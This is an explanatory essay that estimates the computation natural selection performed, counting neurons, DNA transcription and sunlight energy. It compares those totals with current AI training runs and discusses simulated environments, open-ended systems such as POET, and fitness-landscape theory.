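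Simulating 10^25 neurons at their natural speed would therefore take 10^25 to 10^35 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom want to fit a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, into one year. The simulation then has to run a billion times faster, which takes 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s. However, they give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small.

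The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of progress at the rate of the time would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate would make computers about 10^15 times as powerful. That would take the K computer almost exactly to the printed lower end of 10^31, but leave it a thousand times short of 10^34.

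Multiplying these speeds by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives totals between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The total is the same whether the simulation takes a year or a century. All ten orders of magnitude in this range come from differences between the neuron models. If intelligence depends only on roughly how often neurons fire, the lower figures may be right, but if it depends on the chemistry of individual branches of a neuron, they are much too low.

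The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which forecast when companies would be able to afford enough computation to train AI with an impact as great as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra compared the computation required with six biological quantities. The most demanding was the evolution anchor, the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the inputs:

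- The first neurons appeared about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, ago.
- The average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s.
- About 10^21 such animals were alive at any time.

Multiplying the last two numbers gives 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole planet, and multiplying that by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total without rounding the time down would be 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

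Cotra chose a worm as the average ancestor of humans because tiny animals have always been numerous, while large human populations are very recent. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, today's seven or eight billion people do nearly as much computation as all of Cotra's worms, but people did not exist for almost all of the billion years.

Cotra's unrounded total and the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range are both 10^25 FLOP/s. This is partly luck, because the two estimates reach that figure in different ways. Shulman and Bostrom assume 1 FLOP/s per neuron and Cotra assumes about 30, but Cotra also counts fewer neurons, because a typical nematode has only about 300. The agreement therefore doesn't show that either figure for FLOP/s per neuron is right.

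Cotra used the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound, assuming that human-designed training methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it a weight of 10% in the forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt report that one critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would reduce this to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. The figure can be useful as an upper bound on what engineers need even if it is very loose, but judging whether evolution in software is practical requires knowing how loose it is.

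### DNA

Counting only neurons leaves out the roughly three billion years of evolution before neurons existed. That is reasonable if everything worth copying is in the structure of nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom mention that the computer scientist Eric Baum disagrees, arguing that some of the relevant progress came earlier, in the way genomes are organized. On this view, genomes are a good format for describing organisms because small changes to them often produce something that still works. If programmers had to evolve such a format for code, they would have to repeat some of the evolution that took place in bacteria.

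Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, provide data for a count that includes all life. They multiplied the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the typical size of its genome, and estimated a total of about 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. The uncertainty is large (± 3.6 × 10^37), but rough checks based on the concentration of DNA in soil and water gave totals within a factor of ten of this estimate.

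They then treated the biosphere as a computer whose basic operation is transcription, in which a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA so that it can use the information. The copying machinery handles about 30 bases per second. If cells were transcribing all the DNA on Earth at once, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^39 operations per second. But even actively growing *E. coli* uses only about a quarter of its genes at any time, and in nature the share is probably much smaller. Landenmark and colleagues therefore also give a conservative figure of more than 10^24 operations per second.

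The conservative rate of 10^24 operations per second can only be a lower bound. There are about 5 × 10^30 living cells, so at that rate the average cell would transcribe one base every two months. The true rate must lie between this figure and the maximum, which is fifteen orders of magnitude higher. If today's biosphere had existed for four billion years, the totals would be about 10^41 operations at the conservative rate and 2 × 10^56 at the maximum. Both totals are somewhat too high, because plants hold about two-thirds of the DNA and evolved relatively recently.

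The computer scientist Matt Mahoney estimated 10^50 operations over the history of life, which falls between these totals. If the number of cells had always been what it is today, that would be about 160 operations per cell per second, which is much easier to believe than either extreme.

These numbers are hard to compare with the neuron counts. Transcribing a base is not a FLOP, and simulating the chemistry involved would take far more than one. On the other hand, very little transcription contributes to the search for better designs. A cell may transcribe the gene for a digestive enzyme a thousand times just to get food, while only mutations give selection something new to work on. The DNA totals therefore measure how much biological activity there has been, and a programmer who could evaluate designs without simulating their metabolism would not have to match them.

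### Sunlight

Another limit comes from energy. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. *Bits per Joule* calculates that this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Ordinary computation constantly erases bits, so the energy that reaches Earth limits how much computation of this kind could have happened here, whatever did the computing.

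Ahuja and Schmidt describe how Ege Erdil turned this into an estimate. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Erdil first divided it by the Landauer limit at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, to get 10^47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions.

| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| A FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
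| Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the energy did nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 2 |

The deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's result corresponds to a deduction of 11 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

Only part of this bound is a physical limit. Dividing the energy in the sunlight reaching Earth over a billion years by the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin gives about 10^54 bit erasures, which no ordinary computation on Earth could have exceeded in that time. The remaining nine orders of magnitude come from judgments about brains, bits and ecosystems. In the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil agreed that the bound was loose, and said that a loose bound is much easier to justify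 for a poorly understood physical process.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Cotra's estimate. They argued that the average joule reaching Earth does less computation than the average joule a person uses, because most sunlight warms rocks and water. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy available by the energy a human needs per FLOP. It gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the energy in a person's food and 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the energy the brain uses, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

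These bounds seem far too low for the method. Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it does 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP takes 2 × 10^-14 joules. Dividing the energy budget by the energy per FLOP gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over a million times more than the reported bound. The losses that Ahuja and Schmidt mention, from sunlight that the atmosphere absorbs or Earth reflects into space, only halve this. Even the lowest estimate they cite for the brain, 10^12 FLOP/s, would give 2 × 10^44 FLOP.

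The most likely explanation is that the calculation covers one year instead of a billion. Besides the upper bounds, Ahuja and Schmidt report best guesses of 9 × 10^37 FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10^37 for food, both close to what one year of sunlight gives after those losses. Over a billion years they would be about 10^47 and 2 × 10^46. If we also apply Erdil's deduction for energy that didn't contribute to evolution, the brain figure falls to between 10^44 and 10^45. With these corrections, the calculation from human energy use supports Erdil's estimate.

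A limit on how much computation evolution did also doesn't limit how much is needed to imitate it. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. A protein folds in a moment, using almost no energy, but a computer calculating every atom's movement has to do a lot of computation to get the same result. The energy bound is relevant to a programmer only if a fairly abstract simulation of brains is good enough.

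### The estimates compared

The table below gives each estimate as a total. For DNA, one operation counts as one FLOP, which is only a convention.

| What the estimate counts | Source | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, printed range | Shulman and Bostrom | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Neurons, most abstract model | Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, recalculated | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Neurons, simple model | Same | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
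| Neurons, Hodgkin-Huxley model | Same | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Neurons, most detailed model | Same | 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Worm-like nervous systems | Cotra | 10^41 FLOP |
| Transcription, conservative rate | Landenmark and colleagues, over 4 billion years | more than 10^41 operations |
| Transcription of all DNA at once | Same | 2 × 10^56 operations |
| Molecular operations | Mahoney | 10^50 operations |
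| Sunlight, Landauer limit with deductions | Erdil | 10^45 FLOP |
| Sunlight, energy in human food | Ahuja and Schmidt, as published | 2 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Sunlight, energy used by the brain | Ahuja and Schmidt, as published | 6 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Sunlight, energy used by the brain | Same method, recalculated for a billion years | about 10^47 FLOP |

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 is close to the bottom of the table. It is reasonable if matching what a neuron does takes a few dozen operations a second. The total should be around a million times higher if this requires a realistic electrical model of each neuron.

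### How much could a better search save?

All these totals are for a search that was not aimed at intelligence. Being more intelligent often doesn't help an animal have more offspring. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before anything it learns becomes useful. A mutation that improves learning then spreads slowly or disappears, so later mutations have fewer chances to build on it.

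Much of the rest of natural selection had nothing to do with brains. Immune systems and parasites, for example, have been adapting to each other for hundreds of millions of years. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always killed the embryo, because it has no record that they are fatal and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer could write a program that records which mutations fail and uses the results to predict the effects of similar ones. The engineer could also select only for intelligence, make the tests gradually harder, and notice when the population is stuck on a mediocre design.

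The tests could be short as well. The neuron counts cover every animal's whole life, most of which reveals little about the animal's intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think a programmer could plausibly judge a candidate with far fewer operations than simulating a lifetime of brain activity would take.

Savings like these can multiply. Suppose that one-thousandth of natural selection acted on intelligence, that a good test takes one-thousandth of a lifetime, and that avoiding hopeless mutations makes the search ten times faster. If these savings don't overlap, they reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^7. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Shulman and Bostrom write that for all we know the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

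The largest of these is hard to reconcile with a low starting estimate. Saving 25 orders of magnitude on 3 × 10^41 FLOP leaves 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which the K computer could have done in three seconds. If any familiar technique saved that much, somebody would probably have evolved general intelligence by accident years ago. Savings that large are more believable if the starting figure is around 10^51 FLOP, or if they depend on a method nobody has discovered yet.

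A search in software could also be less efficient than nature's. Ahuja and Schmidt summarize a review by Jennifer Lin, who argues that evolution searched a space of designs that is much larger than the one AI researchers search and that nobody knows how to describe. For instance, brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, and the wiring can change during an animal's life. A programmer has to decide in advance which features of a design can vary. Extra computing power won't help if the programmer leaves out the features that matter, but with too many useless features, the search may take longer than evolution did.

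Evolution on Earth may have been lucky. If a search succeeds only once in 10^20 runs, repeating it until it works multiplies the computation by about 10^20. But Erdil, building on a comment by John Schulman, shows in a forum post that running one search for longer can take much less computation than starting many. In the hard-steps model, a small chance of success grows as *t*^*n*, where *t* is the length of the run and *n* is the number of hard steps. With ten hard steps, a run that lasts 100 times as long is about 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely to succeed, so accounting for luck multiplies the computation by only about 100.

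A chance of one in 10^20 adds about 20/*n* orders of magnitude to the computation required, where *n* is the number of hard steps. Erdil infers this chance from Robin Hanson's model of how far apart expanding civilizations are. The timing of evolution on Earth suggests two to four hard steps, which would add between five and ten orders of magnitude. That could cancel the entire reduction from a better search. The increase could also be much larger, because in an infinite universe the true chance might be far below one in 10^20.

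### How far away are today's computers?

The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have used about twice as much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports *New York Times* figures that put its training at nearly 10^27 calculations. This is plausible given the hardware. OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. If each did 10^15 useful operations per second, the chips would take about four months to reach 10^27.

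Cotra's worms would have done that much computation in 100 seconds. The gap to the evolution anchor is fourteen orders of magnitude. It may close faster than Shulman and Bostrom expected, because the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 17 months. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that the growth rate could be anywhere from fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a range of 18 to 23 years.

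Few people would expect this growth to continue for 20 years. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth since 2010 has come from higher spending, which cannot rise much faster than the economy forever. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their most economical length, about nine months, around 2027. Companies may also find better uses for their chips. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP.

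In the long run, the computation used in a single training run cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table below starts from 10^27 FLOP and uses the fivefold growth of recent training runs and the slower 2.5-fold rate.

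| Total required | Basis | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | Cotra, with savings of 10 orders of magnitude | 6 | 10 |
| 10^36 FLOP | Cotra, with savings of 5 orders of magnitude | 13 | 23 |
| 10^41 FLOP | Cotra | 20 | 35 |
| 10^45 FLOP | Erdil | 26 | 45 |
| 3 × 10^51 FLOP | Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons | 35 | 62 |

Ordinary computers on Earth probably couldn't perform the computations in the lower rows. Current Nvidia chips use about 10^-11 joules per operation, according to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025). At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^30 joules, which is Earth's whole energy budget for 250,000 years. The less precise arithmetic that companies use to train AI uses less energy, but only by a factor of ten or a hundred.

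Better chips could reduce this greatly, but the same paper puts the Landauer limit for a 32-bit operation at roughly 10^-19 joules. Finishing in a year on 1% of Earth's energy budget would require chips that use no more than four times that minimum. Simulating neurons in more detail would put the search beyond even chips that reached the limit, unless it ran for much longer or drew its power from space. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue more generally in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that thermodynamics will eventually limit the exponential growth of computation. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle escape the Landauer limit, but nobody trains AI on them.

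A directed search could be feasible. If better methods needed ten orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra estimates, today's chips would use about 10^20 joules, as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 13 minutes. Whether we will soon be able to run the search therefore depends mostly on savings that nobody knows how to estimate, and on how much computation it takes to simulate the programs' environment.

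## The cost and richness of the environment

The estimates based on neurons count what animals' brains did but leave out the world the animals lived in. Neurons respond to what an animal sees, smells and touches, and natural selection kept the brains whose owners coped best. As Shulman and Bostrom put it, evolution had a physically realistic world "for free". A programmer needs computing power for every part of the world that the computer simulates, and this could take much less than simulating the brains or vastly more.

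In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere (2022) objected that Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP was too low because simulating the environment also takes computation. Sempere's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Training AlphaGo requires running its neural network and keeping track of the board. Tracking a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a world that can produce intelligent animals might take a great deal.

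Sempere didn't know how detailed such a world would have to be, and gave a very wide range. The low end is Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The high end is a whole planet, simulated as precisely as meteorologists now simulate the atmosphere. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, pointed out that the important comparison is between the computation needed for the world and the computation needed for the brains. An extra 10% makes no difference to such a rough estimate, but a factor of 10^10 would be "a disaster".

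### What a simulated world would cost

Ahuja and Schmidt converted both examples into totals for a billion years, which they rounded to 10^16 seconds as Cotra did. Minecraft's hardware would do 5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. For the atmosphere, they used the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, and got 4 × 10^29 FLOP by assuming it would run for a billion years. But the machine took only 25 minutes and about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day, so simulating a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the same as Minecraft.

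Simulating either world would add less than a trillionth to Cotra's total computation. However, the Minecraft figure covers only the surroundings of one player, and a weather model contains nothing for an animal to eat or run away from. Cotra assumes that 10^21 worms are alive at any time, so the computation needed for the environment depends mostly on how much of it must be simulated for each creature.

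One reply to Sempere starts by noting that a programmer could add 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment without noticeably changing Cotra's total, since simulating the worms' neurons already takes 10^25 FLOP/s. Spread over Earth's surface, the added computation is about 10^12 FLOP/s, or roughly one graphics card, for each 10-by-10-meter square. This is probably enough for a detailed physics simulation. Dividing the same computation among ten billion human-sized creatures would give each 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. Dividing it among the worms would give each only 4,000 FLOP/s.

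| Simulated world | FLOP over a billion years | Compared with 10^41 FLOP for the brains |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^27 | less than a trillionth |
| The atmosphere, as on the Earth Simulator | 5 × 10^27 | less than a trillionth |
| 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each of ten billion large animals | 4 × 10^40 | 40% |
| A graphics card for every 10-meter square of Earth | 5 × 10^40 | half |
| A small graphics card (10^11 FLOP/s) for every worm | 10^48 | ten million times |

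A worm with 300 neurons, though, senses mainly touch, temperature and chemicals. Simulating those inputs might take a few thousand operations per second, far fewer than a graphics card performs.

The budget also leaves out some practical problems. Animals, air and water move between squares, so the processors would have to exchange data constantly. Skipping empty areas saves computation, but those areas still have to be in a plausible state when an animal returns. Each generation can be simulated only after the one before it, so adding processors shortens the run only up to a point.

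Progress in AI may not reduce the computation needed to simulate the world, either. Testing fewer candidates or using shorter tests reduces the computation for both the brains and the world, but using simpler neurons reduces it only for the brains. For example, if simpler neurons cut the computation for the brains from 10^45 to 10^41 FLOP, a world that took 10^43 FLOP would go from needing 1% as much computation as the brains to needing a hundred times as much.

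### Does the world need atoms?

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by Meandering Moose, takes the objection much further. Natural selection changes genomes, and an animal's neurons influence which genomes survive only by influencing how many offspring it has. The same is true of its heart, its gut and the weather. Meandering Moose concludes that neurons have no special status in evolution, so a true upper bound has to include all organisms and their surroundings, down to the molecules.

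The calculation starts with 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. It allows one operation per atom per second, for 10^16 seconds:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60

The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is probably a typo. It also gives the number of atoms as 10^40, although the inputs multiply to 10^44. The corrected total, 10^60, is 10^19 times Cotra's. It is also a million times the 10^54 bit erasures that a billion years of sunlight could power at the Landauer limit, so no ordinary computer running on Earth's sunlight could complete the computation even in the time evolution took.

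Simulating every atom in the environment would take far more than 10^60 operations. The atmosphere contains about 10^44 atoms, and the oceans contain around a thousand times more. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so simulating one second takes about 10^15 steps. Ahuja and Schmidt add that the number of operations grows faster than the number of atoms, because atoms affect each other.

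Hardly anyone thinks a programmer would need this much detail, and Meandering Moose sees little reason to expect us to reach the bound. Selection responds to outcomes such as whether an animal found food, and a computer can usually work these out without simulating atoms. To decide whether a wolf catches a hare, a program needs their positions, their speeds and a few facts about the ground. Hearts and guts influenced which genomes survived, but a program can replace them with a rule that subtracts energy for running and adds energy for eating.

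It is much harder to say how much detail would be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt considered simulating only what the sharpest senses among our ancestors could perceive, but this would leave out microbes, which affected our evolution even though no animal can see them. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up. They also realized that a figure based on such a world would be speculation about what might be enough rather than an estimate of what evolution did.

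Using robots would provide real physics without any simulation. Shulman and Bostrom reject this option because robots are expensive and can't operate faster than real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

### What a rich environment provides

Earth's physical detail helped make it a place where intelligence could evolve, but so did the presence of other organisms, which were evolving too. When hares become faster, wolves find them harder to catch, even if the landscape stays the same. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, give the example of giraffes and tall trees. Evolution produced both the problem of reaching leaves high in the trees and a solution to it, the giraffe.

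New species also create new niches, or ways to survive and reproduce. A lineage can acquire an ability in one niche and later use it in another. Niches differ in difficulty, which matters because selection can't improve a population on a problem that every member fails or every member solves.

Intelligence also needs surroundings in which learning is useful. If the same behavior works in every generation, natural selection can make it an instinct, and an animal that has to learn it wastes time. If conditions change from day to day, what an animal learns is soon useless. Learning is most useful to animals that live fairly long, in surroundings that vary between generations but stay stable within a lifetime.

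A computer can provide all of this without simulating much physics. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment quite unlike our ancestors' would plausibly work better than a copy of nature. A programmer could directly reward abstract reasoning and general problem solving, while natural selection often favored fast reflexes or good eyesight. They mention theorem proving and simple game tournaments as abstract environments that AI programs already use.

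Go shows that such an environment can take little computation to simulate. The board has only 361 points, but a player faces harder problems as long as its opponent keeps improving. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself, while its successor learned without any human games.

This is good evidence that a challenging environment can take little compute to run, but it doesn't show that such an environment can produce general intelligence. A better opponent makes Go harder, but the task is still to win at Go. Wang and colleagues write that no amount of coevolution on a fixed task will produce an intelligence that can write poetry, do philosophy and invent mathematics, and they conclude that the tasks have to change. Mathematics might be an exception, because it contains problems of unlimited variety. Cotra thought that some mathematical environments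 that take little compute might be rich enough to support very intelligent programs. But somebody has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and it isn't clear that a program evolved only to prove theorems could do anything else.

A program can also learn from recorded data, such as text, which avoids the computation needed to simulate a world. However, a recording can't respond to what the program does. To replace a responsive world, a collection of recordings would have to contain the result of every action the program might try.

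### Environments that change with the learner

Wang and colleagues built POET to find out whether a computer could invent problems as well as solve them. In POET, a small neural network controls a simulated two-legged robot on a two-dimensional obstacle course. A few numbers describe each course, including stump height, gap width and ground roughness.

POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, and then repeats three operations:

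1. It randomly changes the numbers that describe existing courses. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and gives priority to the most unusual ones.
2. It improves the robot on each course by an evolutionary method. The computer makes 512 slightly altered copies of the network, scores them, and shifts the network toward the alterations that did well.
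3. It tries robots from other courses on each course, and replaces the resident robot if a visitor does better.

Moving robots between courses had surprising benefits. In one run, a robot on flat ground learned to move in a crouch and stopped improving. POET then created a course with small stumps and put a copy of the robot there. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved it back to the flat course, it walked faster and used less energy than the original. Its score eventually reached 349, compared with 309 for the crouching robot given the same amount of computation.

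Wang and colleagues then tested whether the changing courses were necessary. They took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new robots directly on each. A robot needed 230 points to pass, but the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Robots lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. In another test, robots practiced on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target, with as much computation as POET had used. They often solved the easier targets but failed on the harder ones. When Wang and colleagues switched off the transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

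These comparisons favor POET somewhat, because all the targets were courses it had already solved. POET is not guaranteed to solve a particular course chosen in advance. Still, the comparisons show that the same learning method can succeed or fail on a problem depending on which other problems it is trained on along the way.

POET eventually ran out of new problems. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), several of the same researchers counted the new courses that the program created and later solved. The count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds, because stumps, gaps and rough ground can only be combined in so many ways. The researchers then had a second neural network generate the terrain. This network could grow as it mutated, so the landscapes could keep getting more intricate.

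The researchers also needed to recognize a new kind of problem without describing it in advance, so they compared how each course ranked the existing robots. A robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. A course that changes the ranking therefore probably tests something different.

With these changes, the program kept producing and solving new courses almost steadily for all 60,000 rounds, which took 12 days on 750 processor cores. But the researchers expected even this version to stop eventually, because there are only so many landscapes a two-legged robot can cross.

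### From obstacle courses to language models

Later researchers developed better ways to choose problems. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, trace this work from POET to unsupervised environment design, in which a program creates or selects solvable environments for a learner. One version looks for environments where the learner does much worse than it could. Researchers now often have language models write the environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a gradual shift from fixed environments to ones that evolve with the learner.

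In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the environments and the programs that act in them, as opponents in a game. The programs also worked in standard test environments they had not encountered before, such as a new town in a driving simulator. But these tests had the same structure as the evolved environments and were much simpler, so they show only that the programs could handle easier versions of familiar tasks.

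*SimWorld Studio* (2026) gives a language model the tools of a video-game engine to build realistic 3D streets and cities. Another language model has to find its way through them. In one experiment, the researchers increased the number of training worlds from 1 to 30, and success in unfamiliar worlds rose by 5.5 percentage points. The total amount of training stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that variety helps.

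In another experiment, the worlds became harder whenever the learner mastered the current level. After its failures, the learner wrote down rules, such as turning around first if the goal is behind it. It then succeeded in 90% of trials on a separate navigation test, compared with 72% after training at a fixed difficulty and 50% without training.

Fan and colleagues worked with tasks that an AI system carries out by typing commands into a computer. They collected 47,678 existing environments and kept 127, because the others were faulty or too easy for a leading model. They then added newly generated environments to reach 500. A language model made each environment harder over 15 generations by adding steps, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill. Automatic checks confirmed that a reference solution still worked and that a system could not pass by doing nothing. By the end, three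 leading models solved none of the tasks.

They then trained two smaller models on these environments, starting with the easiest generation. The table compares the models' best scores on a separate set of command-line tasks with the results of two other ways of creating hard environments.

| Training environments | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Several difficult tasks merged into one | 60.0% | 52.8% |
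| New tasks based on the learner's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Existing tasks made harder over 15 generations | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Training on the evolved tasks raised the two models' scores by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points. It also worked better than tailoring tasks to the learner's failures. Fan and colleagues think this is because a learner's failures reveal only the weaknesses that show up in its existing tasks, and those failures become rarer as it improves.

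### Do richer environments produce more general ability?

These experiments show that varied and increasingly difficult environments help a program learn one kind of task, and that the improvement carries over to new examples of that task. None of them shows that richer environments produce general intelligence. The robots trained in obstacle courses were tested only on obstacle courses, and Enhanced POET's robots tended to specialize in particular ones. The navigation models only had to navigate. Command-line tasks are more varied, but Fan and colleagues did not test whether their models improved at anything else.

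The experiments from 2026 are also weak evidence about evolution because their learners were language models, which already had broad abilities from training on human writing. A better experiment would start with programs that lack such abilities, give one group a rich environment and another a narrow one, allow both the same amount of computation, and then test them on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

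### What a programmer could leave out

A programmer could almost certainly leave out the atoms, most of the chemistry inside bodies, and any part of the planet that no creature visits or depends on. Copies of the evolving programs could replace many of the predators, prey and rivals, just as a Go program can play against a copy of itself. With these simplifications, simulating the world might take no more computation than simulating the brains.

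Nobody knows how to replace the process that kept creating new kinds of problems for organisms on Earth. The organisms drove it themselves by evolving and changing their surroundings. In POET, people limited the world to obstacle courses, and the program could only vary them. Language models can generate a much wider range of tasks, but they rely on what people have written about the world. A programmer who uses one brings human knowledge into the search, so its success wouldn't show that blind variation and selection could have succeeded alone. More computing power would let a programmer run a larger world for longer, but POET stopped finding new problems because its world didn't allow any more.

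## Theory: what mutation and selection can find, and how fast

Even in a rich enough world, mutation and selection have to find good designs among many more bad ones. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^*L* possible genomes of length *L*. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each had carried a different genome, together they could have covered every possible sequence of 50 to 66 letters, and a million times as many creatures would have added only ten letters to that length.

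Baum's estimate covers only one planet, but adding more would make little difference. Even 10^1000 planets with 10^40 creatures each could try every possible sequence only up to a length of about 1,700 letters. Peck and Waxman (2025) note in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* that no known organism with DNA has a genome shorter than 150,000 letters.

Evolution did not have to try every genome, because many different genomes produce a working animal. Blind guessing would have been enough if, say, one random genome in a billion did. *Book Review* (Palermo, 2020) recounts Baum's estimate that human DNA amounts to a program of about 80 million bits. There are 2^80,000,000 programs of that length, a number with 24 million digits. For guessing to find one as good as human DNA, the number of such programs would need to have almost as many digits.

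Baum compared this with an imaginary method that finds the best program of *n* bits after only *n*^4 tries. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 tries, which evolution may well have made. Nobody has such a method for programs in general. Palermo suggests that hill climbing, which makes small changes to a good solution and keeps the improvements, could come close if the solution need not be the very best. Baum attributes its power to testing each change together with everything already in place, which shows whether the change helps. Hill climbing works only if better designs tend to be a small change away from slightly worse ones, so evolution's success must depend heavily on how good and bad genomes are arranged in the space of possible genomes.

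### Epistasis and the NK model

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genome and treats genomes one mutation apart as neighbors. A population climbs by moving to fitter neighbors and stops at a peak, where any single mutation lowers fitness. The landscape is smooth if each mutation is either always good or always bad. It becomes rugged through epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present.

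Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed the NK model in the late 1980s to study epistasis. In the model, a genome has *N* genes, and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* other genes. Researchers usually draw these contributions at random, but a small example with chosen numbers shows the effect of *K*.

Suppose there are three genes, each on or off. With *K* = 0, a gene adds 3 if it is on and 2 if it is off. With *K* = 1, the genes form a circle, and each gene's contribution also depends on the next gene. A gene adds 3 if both are on, 2 if both are off, 1 if only the gene itself is on, and 0 if only the next one is on.

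| Genes switched on | Fitness with *K* = 0 | Fitness with *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| One | 7 | 3 |
| Two | 8 | 4 |
| All three | 9 | 9 |

With *K* = 0, a population can switch the genes on in any of six orders, and every step raises its fitness. With *K* = 1, a population with no genes on is stuck at a fitness of 6, because any single mutation halves it. A population with one gene on could end up at either peak. Switching that gene off raises fitness to 6, while switching on a second gene raises it to 4, and switching on the third then raises it to 9.

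Biologists call the pattern at the lower peak reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two mutations is harmful alone but helpful once the other is present. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews what theorists have proved about it. Without neutral mutations, a landscape with *n* peaks must contain at least *n* − 1 cases of this pattern. But the pattern does not guarantee more than one peak, because a third gene can provide a way around the obstacle. With many genes, almost every pair can interact in this way on a landscape with only one peak. Measuring how a few pairs of mutations interact is therefore a poor guide to whether a population will get stuck.

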